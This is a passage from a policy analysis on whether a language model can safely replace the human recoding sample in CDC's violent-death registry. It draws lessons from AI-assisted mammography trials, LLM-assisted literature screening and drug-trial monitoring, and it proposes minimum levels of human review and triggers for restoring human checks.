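Congress has not cut the violent-death registry's budget. CDC's *FY 2026 Operating Plan* lists $24.5 million for the registry and $761.4 million for injury prevention as a whole in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. But the CDC injury center that runs the registry had about 250 staff left in October 2025, down from roughly 700 at the start of the year, according to an anonymous source in Axios' *CDC cuts put injury tracking and prevention in limbo* (2025). The health department was reversing many of its latest layoffs that week, so the number may have changed soon afterwards. Axios also reported that the center had lost its whole operations team, which put the registry in doubt.

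The registry survived, and CDC published its report on 2023 deaths in October 2026. The staffing shortage seems to have continued. Safe States Alliance's *Safe States Applauds Bipartisan Call* (2026), a September press release, describes a letter urging the health department to deal with staffing and hiring barriers at the center. ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* cites a union analysis that counted 95 new hires across CDC from January to July 2026, about one for every six people laid off or placed on leave.

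CDC supports state abstractors and checks their data. If fewer CDC staff do that work, more errors will get through unless the states catch them. These cuts don't directly remove the abstractors themselves, because they don't work for CDC.

The states also face a growing number of deadlines. They already have to start entering each death within three months and complete the record within 16 months of the end of the year. CDC's *Modernizing Violent Death and Suicide Surveillance*, an August 2026 forecast of the next round of grants, adds quarterly collections of provisional data. It also requires every program to run at least one modernization pilot. The options include automated extraction, workflow automation and data-quality tools, so a model that checks records would fit easily.

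The forecast lists a total of $84.2 million for 52 awards. If that covers five years, it is $16.8 million a year, the same amount CDC reports giving the states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico in fiscal 2025. The programs would then have to meet more deadlines with the same money. The forecast does not mention the 5% recoding requirement.

The abstractor's job is also demanding and emotionally taxing, according to Ranjit and colleagues. A second abstractor reads about the same deaths as the first, often only to confirm that nothing needs to change.

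In social work, many staff value AI transcription tools because they save time. A council that judges such a tool by hours saved will get better figures when staff check its output less, so it should also measure the errors they find.

### What the human sample costs

The 5% sample looks cheap by a rough calculation. The $16.8 million in grants works out to about $230 for each of the 72,823 deaths recorded for 2023, including those in Puerto Rico. This leaves out any money that states add. The grants also pay for obtaining files, managing data and analysis, so recoding one case should cost well under $230. Even at $230, recoding 5% of all cases would cost about $840,000 a year, or $16,000 per program on average.

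Dropping the sample would therefore free at most about 5% of a program's grant, too little to solve a serious staffing problem. But having a second person code every case could cost up to $16.8 million more. Nobody is likely to pay that, so a model is the only realistic way to give every record a second reading.

### How an added check becomes a replacement

The following example is invented, but each decision in it is one that a sensible manager might make.

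A state has 1,000 deaths a year, and its abstractors code one variable wrong in 80 of the records. The state adds a model that also gets 80 records wrong, including 30 that the abstractors got wrong. The model and the abstractors therefore disagree on 100 records, and each is right on half of them.

To save time, reviewers see the model's answer while they settle the disagreements. They accept it in all 50 cases where it is right and in 20 of the 50 where it is wrong. The number of wrong labels falls from 80 to 50.

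At the end of the year, the manager compares the two checks. The model checked every record and led to 70 changes, while the human check covered a 5% sample and found about four errors. The manager can't tell from this comparison that 20 of the 70 changes were mistakes, or that 50 wrong labels remain.

The human sample now looks redundant, so the manager cuts it from 50 records to 20. In a typical year, reviewers then find one or two errors if they check the original labels and about one if they check the corrected ones, so the sample looks even less useful. If they find none, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. A year or two later, the manager drops the sample and stops paying an expert to label records blind, because the agency already has thousands of "validated" labels.

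Then a new model comes out that makes half as many errors as the old one. The agency tests both against its corrected labels, 50 of which are wrong. The old model gives the same wrong answer as the label on all 50, while the new one does so on only 10.

| Per 1,000 records | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong answers that match a wrong label | 50 | 10 |
| Mismatches with the agency's labels | 30 | 70 |
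| Measured agreement | 97% | 93% |
| True accuracy | 92% | 96% |

The new model loses the test because it is right on 40 records where the agency's labels are wrong. The agency might keep the old model, or adjust the new one's prompt until it makes the old one's mistakes. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 scored far higher against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, which shows how large this effect can be.

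A few hundred blind expert labels would expose the problem, but by this point the agency has no budget for them and no sign that it needs them.

### Breast screening with fewer second readings

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that a shortage of experienced readers makes this hard to sustain in several countries. Screening programs therefore had much the same reason as a registry to try software.

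The best evidence comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. About 90% of mammograms went to a single reader, which brings the average down from 2 readings to about 1.1. That fits the measured 44% drop in reading workload.

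Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it.

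The trial's standard was that the rate with AI must not be more than 20% higher than with double reading. It was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI group met the standard by a small margin. AusDoc's headline goes too far, because a 12% difference could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the AI group had higher sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

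*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that no analysis of the trial measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm, would raise both the detection rate and the sensitivity. It may not explain much of the gain, because sensitivity improved only for invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue.

The trial also can't show what removing most second readings would have done by itself, because it gave the remaining radiologists help in finding cancers at the same time. Its results support the combination of the two changes.

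Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, covered 55,581 women and kept both radiologists while it tested whether software could replace one of them. The radiologists could not see the software's results, so the researchers could compare combinations of readers on the same mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more). The software alone found 2% fewer than the two radiologists (7% fewer to 4% more). According to Healthcare in Europe, two radiologists recalled 1,629 women for further tests, one radiologist plus the software recalled 1,556, and the software alone recalled 861.

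Results from routine screening are in the same direction, although they don't come from randomized comparisons. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after AI was introduced into screening in Denmark, cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading workload fell by a third.

In an interview with Ireland's health service, the HSE, the radiologist Gerald Lip said that Sweden was about to switch to one human reader plus AI, while Britain and Norway were still running trials.

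### Literature reviews and drug trials

Researchers who review medical literature also use double checks, because one person screening hundreds of abstracts can easily miss a relevant study. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that changed its method partway through. For the original searches, two people independently screened all 648 titles and abstracts. For the September 2026 update, ChatGPT sorted 277 new records into potentially eligible, uncertain and ineligible, and one person checked each record, so none was excluded based on ChatGPT's sorting alone.

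The team kept a second human reader for the harder decisions. Two people independently assessed the full text of all 76 papers that passed the first screening, and eight of those papers entered the review. One person verified the data that the model had helped extract, and another then checked the summary table.

The change saved 277 readings of a title and abstract, which is less than five hours at a minute each. It also weakened the check more than is apparent from the numbers. One reviewer received the records that the model had marked ineligible and a different reviewer received the rest, so both could tell what the model had answered and may have been swayed by it. If a paper is wrongly rejected at this stage, nobody reads it again.

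The new process may still have been cautious, since it sent 27% of the screened records on to a full reading, compared with 10% in the original searches. But the new searches may also have returned more relevant papers. The review doesn't compare the two methods on the same records or report how often people overruled the model, so it doesn't show whether it was safe for the team to cut the second human check.

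Drug trials started reducing human checks before language models existed. Sponsors used to send monitors to hospitals to compare almost every entry in the trial database with the patient's medical record. Since 2013, US regulators have encouraged sponsors to concentrate on the most important entries and on hospitals whose data look unusual. Monitors still compare the entries they check with the original medical records. A registry that replaced recoding from police files with a model's reading of the narratives would lose that comparison with the original records.

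### What carries over to coded records

The MASAI trial could count missed cancers because most of the dangerous ones eventually cause symptoms and are diagnosed. If an abstractor and a model both miss an eviction, no later event reveals it. For some variables, an agency can check the coding against outside sources, such as court records of evictions or the health records that researchers linked to the registry in Oregon. For the rest, it has to rely on experts who read the source files blind.

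A registry could run its own comparison by randomly assigning some records to a second abstractor and others to the model, settling disagreements by its usual procedure, and then having experts look for the errors that remain. Suppose 3% of labels are still wrong after either kind of check, and the registry wants to rule out an error rate more than two percentage points higher with the model. It would need about 900 records in each group for an 80% chance of showing this for one variable, using a one-sided 5% test.

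That is too many for most states, but ScreenTrustCAD suggests a less demanding design. Second abstractors already recode about 3,600 cases a year nationally. The model could check the same cases, with each check done blind to the other, and experts could label a random sample of those cases from the full files. CDC could then compare what each check would have caught without removing either one.

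The remaining feature, a person who reads every case, does carry over as long as the model replaces only the second reader. But the radiologist and the software both examined the original image, while the model in Ranjit and colleagues' study read a summary written by the person it was checking. In mammography, that would be roughly equivalent to giving the software only the radiologist's written description of each image.

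The amount of human checking also differs. After the cut in Sweden, two radiologists still read about 10% of the mammograms. The registry's minimum before any cut is half that, although its sample serves a different purpose if the records are drawn at random.

### The case for cutting

The best argument for ending the random sample is that reviewers could correct more mistakes in the same hours. In the invented state above, recoding 50 random records would uncover about four errors, compared with about 25 if the 50 came from records where the model's code differs from the abstractor's.

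The hours spent recoding could also go to new cases. If recoding a file takes two hours, 50 files take 100 hours. An abstractor could spend that time trying to get missing police reports. Without them, the registry may have no information about why someone died. Filling those gaps might be more useful to people using the data than a better estimate of the error rate.

Some programs may get little from the sample now. CDC's rules seem to allow a program to file the results and change nothing. If a program does that, its abstractors are rereading distressing files for no benefit.

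These arguments justify moving most human checking to the records where the model disagrees, and ending the random sample for a variable that nobody uses. They don't justify ending it everywhere, because the estimate that checking disagreements is six times as productive depends on error rates that only a random sample can measure. The mixed scheme, which checks the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, gets most of the benefit and still measures those rates. If a program ignores the sample's results, the remedy is to decide in advance how it will act on them.

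### Safeguards for a bad year

An agency should set a written minimum for human review before it starts using the model. The minimum should be a number of records, such as 100 a year, that people recode from the source files without seeing the original label or the model's. Records checked only by the model should never count toward it. A percentage is easier to weaken, because an agency can claim to have checked 100% of its records when people have checked none.

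The agency also needs rules for when to bring human checks back. The numbers below are suggestions for a program with about 1,000 records a year.

| What happens | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| People find more than four errors in 100 agreements on a variable | Recodes all the agreements on that variable for the period |
| The model's disagreement rate rises or falls by more than 3 percentage points in a year | Rechecks another 100 agreements before releasing the data |
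| The agency changes the model, prompt or codebook | Returns the sample to its original size |
| Staff do not finish the human sample before the annual deadline | Publishes the data as unvalidated and finishes the sample before starting the next |
| In casework, the model and the first worker both miss a child in danger | Has a second person read every similar file until the cause is known |

The second rule is meant to catch a new model that repeats more of the abstractors' errors. If the usual disagreement rate is 10%, chance alone will rarely move it by more than about 2.6 percentage points between two years.

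A rule like this is useless if the agency doesn't have the staff time to follow it. Recoding 900 agreements at two hours each would take 1,800 hours, about a year of one person's work. A small program should therefore choose in advance a fallback that takes less work, such as leaving the variable out of that year's release or publishing it with a warning.

Restoring human checks also requires people who can still do the work. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study of physicians who used AI during colonoscopies. In the colonoscopies they performed without it, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before AI came into routine use to 22.4% afterwards. A before-and-after study can't prove that AI caused the drop, but an agency that expects to restore human checks should keep several abstractors in practice.

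One person, with a named deputy, should be responsible for the sample and have the authority to hold back a variable. Ideally, that person's performance targets should not depend on how many cases the program completes. The responsibility also shouldn't rest only with a central office. Axios reported that losing its science office had stopped the injury center from validating and publishing its work.

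Protected funding does not guarantee that a program will have the staff to do its work. The Associated Press' *CDC Has Zombie Programs* (2026) describes programs that still have money from Congress but few or no people to run them, including a $41 million Alzheimer's program and a rape prevention unit. A recoding requirement could likewise remain in force with few or no people to do the recoding.

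Publishing the results would make that harder to hide. Each year, the agency should report how many records people recoded for each variable, how many labels were wrong among the agreements and the disagreements, and which version of the model it used. Fowler and colleagues describe the 5% requirement in the report on 2023 deaths, but they don't say how many cases the states recoded or how many errors the states found. If CDC published those two numbers for every state, researchers could see, before using the data, where the checks had stopped.
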